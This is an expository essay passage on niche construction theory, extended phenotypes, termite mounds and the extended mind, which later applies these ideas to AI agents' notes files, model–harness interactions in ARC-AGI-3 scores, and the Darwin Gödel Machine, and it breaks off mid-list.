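If a population changes its surroundings slowly, selection will also respond slowly. *The evolutionary consequences of niche construction* (Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman, 1996) models this with two genes. The first affects how much of a resource the population produces, and the amount of that resource determines which version of the second gene does better. For earthworms, the first gene might influence how they work the soil and the second how much mucus they secrete.

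Call the version of the first gene that adds to the resource E, and let x be its frequency in the population. The resource R runs from 0 to 1. In the simpler form of the model it equals the average frequency of E over the last n generations, counting the present one:

R = (xₜ + xₜ₋₁ + … + xₜ₋ₙ₊₁) / n

The second gene has versions A and a, and each animal carries two copies. To each animal's fitness the model adds an amount that depends on the resource:

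AA gains εR

Aa gains ε√(R(1 − R))

aa gains ε(1 − R)

The number ε sets how strongly the resource matters. When ε is positive, A does better if R is above one half, and a does better if R is below it. At exactly one half, all three types gain the same.

Suppose that E has been at 90% for a long time and falls to 10% in a single generation, and that the resource is an average over ten generations. In the first generation after the fall, R is still 0.82 because nine of the ten generations in the average have the old frequency, so selection on the second gene does not reverse at once. The table shows how the second gene changes when half of its copies start as A, ε = 0.3 (a value that appears in the researchers' plots), and nothing else affects the gene.

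| Generations since E fell | Resource R | Frequency of A after selection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 52.1% |
| 2 | 0.74 | 53.7% |
| 3 | 0.66 | 54.8% |
| 4 | 0.58 | 55.3% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 55.3% |
| 6 | 0.42 | 54.8% |
| 7 | 0.34 | 53.7% |
| 8 | 0.26 | 52.2% |
| 9 | 0.18 | 50.1% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 47.4% |

A keeps spreading for four generations, although hardly any animals still build up the resource. Selection stops in the fifth generation and reverses in the sixth, but A does not drop below its starting point until the tenth. This is called evolutionary momentum. The same lag also produces evolutionary inertia, in which a population that has reached a stable state takes longer, or needs stronger selection, to leave it.

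The resource can also make a version of a gene spread when it would otherwise disappear. If fitness apart from the resource is 0.95 for AA animals, 1.00 for Aa and 1.05 for aa, selection steadily removes A. With the resource at 0.9 and ε still at 0.3, the total fitnesses become 1.22, 1.09 and 1.08, and A takes over.

A second version of the model drops the assumption that the population alone controls the resource. Some of the resource wears away by itself, and some arrives from elsewhere:

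Rₜ = k₁Rₜ₋₁ + k₂xₜ + k₃

Here k₁ is the share of the resource that survives from one generation to the next, k₂ is the strength of the population's own contribution, and k₃ is the amount that outside processes add. This form leaves out a further term for populations that use up the resource. With k₁ = 0.5, k₂ = 0.4 and k₃ = 0.1, the same fall in E from 90% to 10% lowers the resource from 0.92 to 0.60 in one generation and to 0.44 in the next, so selection reverses after a delay of one generation. With k₁ = 0.8 and the other two at 0.1, the resource falls from 0.95 towards 0.55 and never reaches one half, so selection on the second gene never reverses. How much the builders matter depends on how long their work lasts and how much of the resource would exist without them.

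Code that AI agents write could produce a similar delay, although this is only an analogy. When a company replaces its model, most of its codebase still comes from earlier models, and the company may at first prefer a new model that works well with the patterns in that code. How long this preference lasts would depend on how quickly agents and programmers rewrite the old code, a rate that corresponds to k₁.

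### Milk and the genes for digesting it

Nearly all the two-gene results come from mathematics, but the best-known test of the theory comes from human history. Babies can digest lactose, the sugar in milk, but most adults produce too little of the enzyme lactase and become ill if they drink much milk. In some populations, most adults can digest milk because they carry a version of a gene that keeps the enzyme active. Most of these populations have a long history of dairy farming.

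This pattern could have arisen because dairy farming favoured people who could digest milk, or because people who could already digest milk took up dairy farming. In 1989, Feldman and the geneticist Luca Cavalli-Sforza modelled the first explanation and found that the gene version for digesting milk would become common in the roughly 6,000 years (about 300 generations) available only if the children of milk drinkers nearly always became milk drinkers themselves. Laland and Sterelny review this work in *Seven Reasons (Not) to Neglect Niche Construction* and add that Clare Holden and Ruth Mace later compared populations statistically and concluded that dairy farming came first.

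A rough calculation shows why the habit had to be reliable. By the formula used for the finches' beaks, a version of a gene needs an advantage of about 3.1% per generation to go from 1% of a population to 99% in 300 generations. If only half of its carriers in each generation drank milk, the average advantage would be halved, and the version would reach only about 50% in the same time.

Dairy farming fails Dawkins's condition at the first step, because genetic differences do not explain why some peoples keep cattle and others do not. The herds are therefore not an extended phenotype of anybody's genes, but they have still changed which genes are common. This makes dairy farming a good case for seeing what the two sides disagree about. *The Niche Construction Perspective* (Scott-Phillips et al., 2014), written jointly by Laland and four sceptics, gives each side's account of it in turn.

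In the standard account, dairy farming changed people's diet, adults who could digest milk left more children, and natural selection made their version of the gene more common. The sceptics compare the arrival of herds to a change in the climate. Either can alter which genes do well, but natural selection is what changes the gene frequencies. They reserve the term "evolutionary process" for selection, mutation, migration and genetic drift (chance changes in how common genes are), which change those frequencies directly.

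Laland argues that treating dairy farming as a background condition leaves out the cause that most needs explaining. Unlike a climate, the milk supply grows as more people keep cows, and they keep cows because of knowledge they pass on and act upon. The change in the environment therefore has a direction and depends on how many people are making it. Earlier selection on genes cannot explain the farming, since there are no genes for dairy farming. Biologists using the standard approach had long favoured the explanation that the genes for digesting milk came first, and Laland credits people sympathetic to niche construction with the work that corrected it.

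The sceptics reply that a wrong hypothesis within a theory does not count against the theory, which can explain the corrected sequence of events just as well. They say niche-construction theory would have to predict something that standard theory could not explain to justify its larger claims. Both sides agree that their accounts of milk now differ more in style of explanation than in findings or predictions. This counts against the claim that evolutionary theory needs rebuilding, but it is less damaging to Laland's more modest claim that biologists who think about niche construction are more likely to ask whether dairy farming came first.

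Dairy farming is a fairly simple case because the habit itself changes the diet. Yam growing in West Africa affected selection through more steps. Growers cleared forest, which left more standing water, where more malaria-carrying mosquitoes bred. This strengthened selection for the sickle-cell version of a blood gene, which protects people with one copy against malaria. Rain also affects the amount of standing water, so counting yam growers would not predict how common that version becomes. *Cultural niche construction and human evolution* (Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman, 2001) uses this example to explain why it puts a resource between the human habit and the gene.

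That paper also replaces the first gene in its model with a habit that children learn from their parents. If children of couples in which only one parent has the habit have an even chance of taking it up, the model mostly behaves as it did with two genes. The results change when children favour one option. Suppose that people with the habit have a fitness of 1.1 and people without it 0.9, but only a quarter of the children of mixed couples take it up. When people without the habit are rare, nearly all of them are in mixed couples, so three quarters of their children also lack it. If fitness were equal, one half would be enough to keep their share of the population steady. Their share therefore grows by a factor of 1.5 × 0.9/1.1, or about 1.23, per generation, and the useful habit dies out. A learned habit also usually spreads faster than a gene would, which shortens the lag before selection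 on the second gene responds.

### The argument over the definition

The dispute predates the joint paper. In 2004 Laland argued that the extended phenotype leaves out much of the feedback from what organisms build. The 2016 introduction summarises his side's position that Dawkins's approach neglects a dam's effects on other genes and has no separate place for the legacy a dam leaves to later generations. On this view, the approach also requires the building to have a genetic basis, although learned behaviour can change selection too. Dairy farming is one example, and another is the Galápagos woodpecker finch, which learns to dig out insects with cactus spines. Laland and Sterelny suggest that this habit has probably favoured a bill that can handle tools over the sharp, pointed bill of a woodpecker.

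In a reply the same year, Dawkins accepted that organisms change their surroundings but objected to calling all such changes "construction". A beaver benefits from the lake it builds, and selection has shaped how it builds. Bacteria that released oxygen as waste changed the atmosphere, but selection did not favour them for making air that animals could breathe. Dawkins wanted to keep "niche construction" for cases like the beaver's, which he regarded as a special case of the extended phenotype, and to call cases like the bacteria's "niche changing". He thought the temptation to use one term for both was "little short of pernicious", since a single term makes by-products sound like adaptations.

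Dawkins also rejected the idea that causes run in a circle from organisms to environments and back. He pointed out that if an experimenter alters an animal's body, its genes do not change to match, whereas a change in its genes sometimes changes its body. Laland and Sterelny answer that this is true of bodies but not of environments that organisms change consistently over many generations, because such environments alter which genes become common. Both points are correct. As Dawkins's argument requires, milk does not cause the mutation that lets adults digest it, but it causes that mutation to spread once it exists.

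The philosophers Samir Okasha and Kim Sterelny, who reviewed the 2003 book, were friendlier to the theory, but both thought its definition of niche construction was too broad. Okasha wanted to limit it to organisms that alter their own niche. He wrote that if photosynthetic bacteria construct niches, they surely do so in a different sense from beavers, because the effect is so far removed from the activity. Sterelny distinguished organisms that control their environment from those that merely affect it, and suggested that an ordinary animal's effects on its surroundings are unplanned.

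In their 2005 reply, Laland and colleagues defend the broad definition with intermediate cases. Earthworms benefit from their burrows immediately, as beavers do from their dams, but they change the soil slowly, as bacteria changed the air. One activity can also affect the builder, its descendants and other species differently. A pocket gopher's digging favours the plants that gophers like to eat, and grasshoppers thrive on the same plants. Laland and colleagues accept Sterelny's point that selection can refine a weaverbird's nest in a way that it cannot refine a heap of waste, but they deny that this makes the waste less important. For example, the Negev snails' feeding is an adaptation with trivial effects on the desert, but its by-product makes the soil.

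This reply is convincing about importance, but the distinction remains. Explaining why a structure suits its user well requires knowing whether selection shaped it for that purpose, and the broad definition doesn't help with that. A change in the environment can explain why a population's genes changed whether it was an adaptation or an accident. Sterelny seems to have come to a similar view, since a year later he was defending the theory as Laland's co-author. They wrote that their paper's main arguments hold even under Dawkins's narrower sense of the term.

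A harder question is whether niche construction, like natural selection, makes organisms fit their environments. The best example in its favour is again the earthworm. It still has the kidneys of its freshwater ancestors, which produce a lot of urine and ought to leave it short of water on land. It survives there largely because its tunnelling and mucus make water easier to draw from the soil. Laland and Sterelny conclude that a good match can arise either because an organism changes to suit its surroundings or because it changes them to suit itself.

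The sceptics in the 2014 joint paper answer that only selection does this systematically. Selection consistently favours what increases fitness, whereas organisms alter their surroundings for better and for worse. For example, parasites that compete for the same host may kill it faster than any of them would alone. Laland responds that organisms that harmed their own surroundings at random would not survive, so niche construction should help the builder on average, at least in the short term. This seems reasonable for beavers and earthworms, but it relies on selection having removed the builders that did worse. It also covers only the builder, although the theory's broad definition includes effects on every other species. Laland concedes that his theory has no general formal statement about adaptation comparable to the standard one.

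The sceptics also disputed the claim that biologists had neglected the subject. If niche construction includes everything that organisms do to the world, they argue, biologists have studied it since Darwin, for example in work on how predators and prey evolve together or how females' preferences shape males. A review by Manning and Godfray (2004), in *Niche Markets*, had already described the 2003 book as a work of advocacy that made bold claims. Laland replies that earlier work was piecemeal. Odling-Smee and colleagues (1996) had complained more specifically that existing studies of organisms that alter their environment looked only at the genes responsible for the alteration. The two-gene model addressed this gap using the ordinary mathematics of population genetics. Laland can cite it for uncovering effects that few had looked for, but so can the sceptics, since standard methods were enough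 to uncover them.

The argument continued after the joint paper. In *Niche construction*, a 2017 post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, the evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne called the wider campaign to extend evolutionary theory largely misguided. He also noted that a foundation had given about 50 researchers, led by Laland, $11 million to pursue it.

### Dams that outlive their builders

The dispute over structures that last for generations has been easier to settle. Laland and colleagues had argued that such structures don't evolve as ordinary adaptations do, and they counted this against Dawkins. In 2008 the biologist Laurent Lehmann brought these structures into Dawkins's framework by treating them as "posthumous extended phenotypes", effects of a gene that continue after the animal that carried it has died. In his model, a population lives in separate local groups, where the animals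 that inherit an altered place are often descendants of those that altered it. A trait that does the builder more harm than good in its own lifetime can still spread if it benefits distant descendants enough.

The calculation for the higher dam can be extended to show the idea, though this is a much simpler version than Lehmann's and the numbers are again invented. Building higher costs the carrier of an allele c = 0.02. The extra height yields b = 0.01 in the builder's own lifetime, all of it to the builder, so on that basis alone the allele would disappear. But the dam lasts, and a share d of its benefit survives into each following generation. Of this, the part that still goes to carriers shrinks by a factor q per generation, as some of the builder's descendants lack the allele and unrelated animals move in. Adding up all the generations gives

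carriers' lead = b / (1 − dq) − c

Suppose the dam keeps 90% of its value each generation. If one child takes over the pond and mates with a beaver from elsewhere, each child of a carrier has a 50% chance of inheriting a rare allele, so q is 0.5. The total benefit is then about 0.018, and the allele is still selected against. If few outsiders arrive, the animals around the pond are mostly related and many of them carry the allele. With q at 0.9, the total benefit rises to about 0.053, and the allele spreads even though building leaves the builders themselves worse off.

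Both sides can claim this result. The joint paper cites it among the achievements that Laland credits to niche-construction models, and the advocates' website includes it in a list of such models, *Evolutionary models of niche construction*. But Lehmann's term for these effects comes from Dawkins, and his model keeps Dawkins's requirement that the benefit return to copies of the responsible gene. A structure can therefore be permanent and still belong to the extended phenotype. The dam's effects on the beavers' other genes fall outside it, and so do dairy herds, which passed from parents to children for thousands of years although there was no gene for keeping cows that could benefit.

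## The termite mound and the notebook: outside structures as parts of a larger whole

Dawkins and Laland disagree about how best to explain a dam, but neither treats it as part of the beaver. The physiologist J. Scott Turner does treat some animal-built structures as parts of the animal. He argues that a structure that functions as an organ belongs to the organism, even if it is made of soil. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue similarly that a notebook that serves as a person's memory can be part of that person's mind. Critics of both ideas ask what separates a part of an organism or a mind from something useful nearby, and the same question applies to an agent's notes file.

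### A lung made of soil

Turner's main example is the mound of *Macrotermes michaelseni*, a termite of the southern African savannas. His *A Superorganism's Fuzzy Boundaries* (Natural History, 2002) describes cones of soil up to nine metres high. The whole colony lives underneath, in a spherical nest about two metres across. The mound has a central chimney and a network of passages that lead to thin-walled tunnels just under its surface.

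A couple of million termites use about as much oxygen as a large rabbit. They also farm a fungus that breaks down the grass and wood they swallow, and the fungus uses about five times as much oxygen as they do. Including soil microbes, the whole nest needs as much oxygen as a cow, which would soon suffocate underground.

Turner measured the air in the nests with miniature sensors. Oxygen held steady at about 19%, against 21% outside, and humidity at about 70%, against 20%. A rough calculation shows how much fresh air this takes. Suppose the nest uses M litres of oxygen an hour, V litres of air pass through it in that time, and oxygen makes up a fraction C of the air inside. When C is steady, the oxygen used equals the oxygen that arrives minus the oxygen that leaves:

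M = V(0.21 − C)

When C is 0.19, V is 50 times M, so the nest needs 50 litres of fresh air for every litre of oxygen it uses. If the flow halved, oxygen would fall to 17%. Too much airflow would dry out the nest, because dry air from outside carries moisture away. The colony therefore does best when the airflow stays within limits.

According to Turner, the termites regulate airflow by rebuilding the mound. Workers add about a fifth of its soil each year, and erosion removes about as much. When the nest gets stuffy, they carry soil upwards faster, so the mound reaches into the stronger winds higher up and more air moves through it. Physiologists call this kind of self-regulation homeostasis, and the usual example is body temperature. Turner therefore calls the mound "an organ of gas exchange" in *Extended physiology of an insect-built structure* (2004).

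Biologists have more than once revised their account of what moves air through the mound. In the 1950s the Swiss scientist Martin Lüscher proposed that the colony's own heat drives a circulation that cools the nest, with warm air rising through the chimney and sinking again near the surface. But when experimenters capped mounds, the temperature in the nests did not change. Turner traced the air and found no such circulation. He concluded that wind pushes air in through the porous soil on one side and sucks it out on the other, and that the mound breathes much like a lung as the wind rises and falls.

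Later measurements suggest that the sun plays a larger role. In 2015 Hunter King, Samuel Ocko and L. Mahadevan found that the daily cycle of heating and cooling drives air through the mounds of an Indian termite. In 2017 a larger team that included Turner found a broadly similar mechanism in *M. michaelseni*. These results don't challenge the idea that the mound exchanges gas, but they weaken the explanation that the colony regulates this exchange by building higher to catch more wind, because height matters less if wind drives less of the airflow.

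Turner argues that the mound is part of the organism because of what the mound does. It exchanges gas with the outside air as lungs do, though without muscles to power it. The colony also maintains the mound continuously, as a body maintains its tissues. Turner concludes that the insects, the fungus, the nest and the mound make up one *extended organism*, whose parts do different jobs and which can reproduce as a whole.

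Turner (2004), in *Extended Phenotypes and Extended Organisms*, finds a paradox in Dawkins's view. Biologists usually describe adaptation as a growing fit between an organism's phenotype and its environment, but if the phenotype includes part of the environment, the organism would be adapting to itself. He proposes basing the theory of adaptation on physiology instead of genes, so that a good fit comes from organisms regulating the conditions around them.

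Dawkins can answer Turner's paradox because he attaches phenotypes to alleles, not to whole organisms. For an allele that makes mounds taller, the mound is a phenotypic effect, and the wind, the soil and all the other genes are the environment. The mound can then fit the wind without anything having to adapt to itself. For a different allele, such as one that affects how termites cope with stale air, the same mound is part of the environment. The paradox arises only if a single boundary between phenotype and environment must hold for every gene in the organism. Deciding whether the mound is part of the organism does require such a boundary, however, and Dawkins's theory does not supply one.

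The difficulty with Turner's line is that it can move very far out. The fungus in the nest competes with faster-growing fungi, whose spores are probably kept from growing by the nest's high level of carbon dioxide. Turner suggests that the fungus may even be manipulating the termites into building a nest that suits it. In that case, Dawkins would count the mound as an extended phenotype of genes in both species, while Turner would count it as an organ of an organism made up of both. Turner also considers coral reefs, and he treats the idea that the whole Earth regulates itself as an open controversy.

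Doing useful work for a termite colony is not enough to make something part of the same whole as the colony. The wind does useful work for the colony too, but we don't count it as part of that whole. The mound is different because the colony builds it, repairs it and changes it when conditions in the nest change.

### Nests with descendants

A young termite colony builds its mound from scratch, so a mound, like the nest in Bateson's objection to Dawkins, leaves no copies of itself. In 1996 the philosopher Kim Sterelny, with K. C. Smith and M. Dickison, argued that some outside structures do leave copies and are themselves replicators.

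They began by conceding a point to developmental systems theory. If "carrying information about a trait" only means varying along with it, genes have no special status. Some butterflies develop different wing colours depending on temperature and day length, so among butterflies with the same genes, these conditions carry information about wing colour. On their view, genes are special because they have a function. Selection has kept certain genes because of the wings they help to make, but it did not produce the temperature or day length for their effects on wings. In this sense genes, unlike these conditions, represent the phenotype.

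This standard is not restricted to DNA. Suppose that young birds learn what a nest looks like from the one they hatch in, and that selection has favoured this learning because it passes on good designs. A pine needle that got into one nest by accident could then turn up in the nests of the next generation. Dawkins said this would not happen with ordinary nests. Sterelny and his colleagues would call such a nest an *extended replicator*, with its own lineage alongside that of the birds' genes.

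Paul Griffiths and Russell Gray, two developmental systems theorists, replied that the definition is too broad. Sterelny's group had hoped to recognise some inheritance outside the genes without counting everything that recurs around an organism. But Griffiths and Gray argued that every resource their own theory treats as inherited qualifies as an extended replicator. They also doubted that the concept helps research much, since biologists who look for competing replicators tend to overlook cooperation among the parts of a system.

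The humidity in a termite nest shows why the definition is hard to keep narrow. Every generation grows up in air at about 70% humidity, and selection has presumably favoured termites that keep it there, so the humidity recurs because of what it does for the colony. But a damp month in one nest does not make its daughter colonies damper. If we also require that accidental changes carry over to the next copy, the definition excludes the humidity but still includes the nest with the pine needle. This narrower definition seems better, and an agent's notes file meets it too.

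Being a replicator counts somewhat against being part of a larger agent. A liver leaves no descendants of its own, and its cells last only as long as the body does. If an agent's notes form a separate lineage, they and the model can have different futures, like two species that live together. The biologist Paul Rainey's account of when people and AI might form one individual also treats reproducing together as central.

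### Otto and his notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, ask where the mind stops and the rest of the world begins. Their first example is Tetris, a computer game in which the player fits falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape by 90 degrees in the head takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while finding and pressing the button that turns it on the screen takes about 300. Players often turn a shape on the screen to help them decide whether it fits at all.

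Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that turns shapes as quickly as the button does. Most people would count the implant's work as part of the player's thinking. If so, the button's work should count too, since the only obvious difference is that it happens outside the skull, and whether that matters is the point in dispute. They conclude that if part of the world does something we would call cognitive "were it done in the head", it is part of the cognitive process. Clark later called this the Parity Principle.

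The second example concerns beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address, and goes to 53rd Street. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed this before he looked it up, because the notebook entry did for him what a stored memory did for her.

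Otto's notebook has four features that make the case convincing to them:

1. Otto rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant.
2. He can get at the information without difficulty.
3. He accepts what he reads there automatically.
4. He accepted the information consciously at some time in the past, and wrote it down for that reason.

They are unsure about the fourth, since a person might acquire beliefs without noticing, but think that the others certainly matter. The fewer of these features a case has, the less natural it is to talk of belief. Someone who often answers "I don't know" without opening their diary does not believe its contents the way Otto believes those of his notebook. Clark argues in *Memento's Revenge* that a book on a shelf at home fails the conditions, and that searching Google on a phone also fails because people do not automatically trust search results.

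Clark rejects the "Otto 2-step", the view that Otto at first believes only that the address is in his notebook and forms a belief about the street after looking it up. He points out that one could describe Inga the same way, as believing that the address is in her memory and then consulting it. Nobody does, since the extra step explains nothing. Clark and Chalmers ask only that the information be there when Otto is likely to need it. He leaves his notebook behind when he showers and could lose it, but Inga also loses access to her memory when she sleeps or gets drunk, and a surgeon could damage it.

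Clark and Chalmers also describe Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards but once wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake, and so walks to 51st Street. This amounts to a swap experiment that holds the person constant and changes the notebook. A difference in behaviour does not by itself make the notebook part of the agent, though. A tourist with a misprinted map also walks to the wrong street, and Clark and Chalmers do not claim that the map is part of the tourist's mind. Their argument depends on Otto having long used and trusted the notebook.

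### Connected to a mind, or part of it

Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They accuse defenders of the extended mind of the *coupling-constitution fallacy*, concluding that one thing is part of another because the two interact closely. As a counterexample, they note that the nerves leading to a muscle are closely linked to it and make it contract, but are not part of it.

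Adams and Aizawa argue that one also needs a theory of what makes a process cognitive, and they offer a two-part one. First, cognitive states must involve "non-derived" content. Words and stop signs mean what they do because people agree on it, whereas a thought about a tree needs no such agreement to be about a tree. Otto's notebook contains only meaning that depends on agreement. Second, cognitive processes work through particular kinds of causal mechanisms. Human memory shows regular patterns, such as better recall of the first and last items on a list than the middle ones, and Adams and Aizawa see little chance of finding similar laws that cover people together with their notepads, photo albums and phones. Their objection is empirical. As Piredda (2017) notes in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, they accept that extended cognition is logically possible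 and deny only that it actually occurs.

Clark replies to the first part by imagining Martians whose brains store pictures of printed words and read them when needed. The pictures would have only conventional meaning, but he thinks they would surely count as Martian memory. He concludes that it is enough for stored words to connect in the right way to states that have meaning of their own, as Otto's words do. On the second part, he argues that the processes inside the head may be just as mixed. For instance, conscious sight and the unconscious use of vision to guide a hand appear to work differently. He adds that a science can study a mixture, as geochemistry does. Adams and Aizawa answer that the possibility of a unified science is no evidence for one, and that existing evidence shows that brains process information quite differently from DVD players or phones.

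The charge of fallacy seems the weaker half of their case. Clark and Chalmers infer that the notebook is part of Otto's mind from its role in guiding what he does, not just from the fact that he always has it with him. A stone he always carried would not help him remember anything. The pencil joke also proves less than it seems to, because parts need not have the abilities of the whole, and a single neuron does not think that 2 + 2 = 4 either. Clark's direct reply, *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, attributes much of the dispute to misunderstanding but identifies a couple of real disagreements. The demand for a theory of the whole is harder to dismiss, because saying that the notebook plays a part in Otto's mind settles little unless one can say what that mind is.

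For software, neither half of Adams and Aizawa's theory draws a clear line between a model and its notes. The notes have their meaning by convention, but so does the model's training text, and it is disputed whether anything in the weights has meaning of its own. Once the scaffold pastes the notes into the prompt, the model processes them the same way as the rest of the prompt, whereas Otto has to read his notebook with his eyes. One can avoid the issue by asking about action instead of thought. Just as Turner can say that a mound exchanges gas without a theory of mind, a tester can ask what carries out a task without deciding whether any of it is thought.

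### Scaffolding by degrees

Sterelny responded differently in 2010. He accepted the extended mind as an extreme case of something much more common, the use of the environment to support thinking, and thought that niche construction describes the common cases better. People build tools for thinking, much as beavers build ponds, and pass them on to later generations.

Humans depend on cooking, which does some of the stomach's work outside the body, but few people would say that a saucepan is part of the stomach. One can explain how humans came to need saucepans, and how cooking changed human bodies, without counting saucepans as part of the digestive system. Sterelny thought that much the same holds for notebooks, and he proposed that supports differ along three dimensions.

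The first is trust. Otto's rivals could steal his notebook, cross out entries or add false ones. If he is rational, he knows this and will hesitate to stake much on an entry alone. A simple rule shows how the stakes matter. Suppose an entry is wrong with probability p, acting on a wrong entry costs L, and checking costs c. Otto should check whenever

p·L > c

If 2% of the entries in Otto's notebook are wrong and a wrong address wastes an hour, trusting the notebook loses him 1.2 minutes on average, so it isn't worth spending two minutes to ask someone. If the entry is an account number to which he is sending £10,000, the average loss is £200, and he should phone first. The chance of an error also depends on the stakes, because his rivals will alter the account number and leave the museum's address alone. Inga's memory makes mistakes too, but nobody chooses them to harm her.

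Parsell (2005), in *The cognitive cost of extending an evolutionary mind into the environment*, finds Sterelny's earlier argument along these lines persuasive. It is a good argument against making automatic acceptance a condition, or at least against assuming that sensible people will often meet that condition. It applies even more strongly to an agent whose notes other people can edit.

The second dimension is how closely a resource and its user have adapted to each other. A public street map works equally well for anyone, whereas a notebook full of private abbreviations works for one person, who has also learned where everything is in it and would find it hard to replace.

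*ChatGPT, extended* (Smart, Clowes and Clark, 2025) describes a language model at the map end of this range. The model, called Digital Andy, draws on a searchable database of passages from 58 of Clark's publications, nearly a million words in all. When a user asks a question, a program finds the passages closest in meaning and adds them to the prompt, and the model answers in Clark's style. The paper concludes that Digital Andy is not an extended system, which is notable because Clark is a co-author. It would score low on Sterelny's second dimension in any case, because the same database works unchanged with several different models, as does a notes file in plain English. A model trained inside one particular harness is nearer the other end, since the training has fitted its weights to that software.

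Sterelny's third dimension is whether a resource belongs to one user or to many. A cast of actors can put on a play that none of them knows in full, because each relies on cues from the others. If everything an actor relied on were part of that actor's mind, the actors would be parts of one another's minds. Sterelny found it more sensible to say that each actor knows a part and needs a lot of support to perform it. The cast may also be an agent, but the support does not belong to any one member. Likewise, a codebase that twenty agents edit is hard to assign to any one of them.

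Sterelny also held that the resources that matter most for human thinking are those that one generation collectively provides for the next. Greenwood (2015), in *Is mind extended or scaffolded?*, argues that the most important resources are instead those that build brains in the first place. In early emotional life, one carer provides these to one child, and each responds to the other. She also argues that some genuine cases of extended mind, such as using an unfamiliar tool, fail Sterelny's criteria. If she is right, a close fit between tool and user is strong evidence that they form a unit, but they can form a unit without it.

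### Seven tests for a part of a larger agent

Together these arguments suggest seven tests. The arguments are mostly about termites and people, so applying the tests to a coding agent is an extrapolation. An outside part can pass any of the tests to a greater or lesser degree. A street guide whom a tourist trusts could pass the first three, so the last four matter more.

1. The part does a job that would count as the agent's own if it happened inside. Storing the fact that the tests need a database would qualify, but supplying the electricity would not.
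2. The agent uses it whenever it is relevant and can reach it easily. Notes that the scaffold loads in every session do better here than a comment in a file that the model may never open.
3. The agent acts on what it finds there without checking, even when a mistake would be expensive. An experimenter can plant a false line in the notes and raise the stakes until the agent starts to check.
4. The agent maintains it and corrects it when something goes wrong, as termites rebuild a mound when the air is stale. If a few of the sixty lines are wrong and stay wrong for weeks, the notes do badly.
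5. The part and the agent have adapted to each other, so that exchanging either one makes the work worse. If a rival model does just as well with the same notes, they are more like a constructed niche than an organ.
6. No other agent relies on it to the same extent.
7. The part and the agent persist, multiply and disappear together. Notes that stay in use after the company has replaced the model fail this test, and so do notes that spread to projects where the model has never worked.

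## Evolving the harness around a frozen model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games that come without instructions, so players must find out by trial what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of them. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in November 2026, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it was the first model to do so. The same model scored 70.3% in a different harness.

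ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, explains the two harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard harness is a minimal interface that every company's model has to use. Between moves, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, lets each model use the features its developer built for long tasks. For OpenAI's models, these features keep the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations, so the model does not have to work out the game again after every move.

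ARC Prize ran an earlier version, GPT-6 Astra, at six levels of reasoning effort in both harnesses. The model scored from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter. The best run cost about $26,000 in the standard harness and about $19,000 with the adapter.

OpenAI had already complained about the standard harness. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% there because the harness discards the model's reasoning after each action. Keeping the reasoning and condensing old context tripled the score, according to OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*. OpenAI pointed out that commercial developers fit their harnesses to each model. ARC Prize replied that only a common setup allows a fair comparison. It now reports both results, saying they measure different things.

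GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% depended on both the model and the harness, although The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, attributes it to the harness alone. The settings that helped GPT-6 Astra reach that score helped GPT-5.6 Sol much less, and the 62.7% also came from a harness. An experimenter has to vary both the model and the harness to find out what each contributes.

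### Changing one part at a time

The smallest experiment that does this needs two models and two harnesses, which makes four combinations. Here are ARC-AGI-3 scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2:

| Model | Standard harness | Developer's own features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

Three of the scores are from Faisal's article. The 97.7% is from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't label the harness, but a score so far above the model's standard result almost certainly came from the adapter. Fable 5.2 leads in the standard harness and Astra leads with the adapter, so which model is better at these games depends on the harness.

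If each part made its own fixed contribution, changing the harness would add the same number of points to both models. The difference between the two gains measures how far this fails. Write S(m, h) for the score of model m in harness h:

interaction = [S(B, 2) − S(B, 1)] − [S(A, 2) − S(A, 1)]

With Astra as B and Fable 5.2 as A, this is 29.7 − 16.5, or about 13 points. Some of that difference reflects the test's ceiling, since Fable 5.2 started at 81.2% and could gain at most 18.8 points. A ceiling can narrow the gap between two scores but can't reverse their order.

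However, the adapter in the right-hand column is different software for each developer, so the table compares three harnesses, not two. A clean swap experiment would run the same harness code with each model. Running all four combinations of model and harness can also reveal a habit that appears in only one of them, which would be missed if either part were tested only in other combinations.

Researchers who automate harness improvement routinely run such swaps. They freeze the model, change the code around it many times, keep what works, and then check whether the resulting harness still works with other models.

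### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2007 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are infeasible for real software. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead presents a system that rewrites itself, tests the result on programming problems, and keeps a growing archive of its versions.

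It begins with a single coding agent built around a frozen model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent has one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing whole files. Each iteration then goes as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive. Agents with higher scores have a better chance, and so do agents with few children, so that a promising version doesn't go unexplored because a slightly better one exists. Every agent keeps some chance of being picked.
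2. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs and proposes one new feature for itself.
3. The parent writes that feature into a copy of its own code. The copy is the child.
4. The child tries ten problems. If it can still edit code, it tries 50 more, and the strongest children go on to 200.
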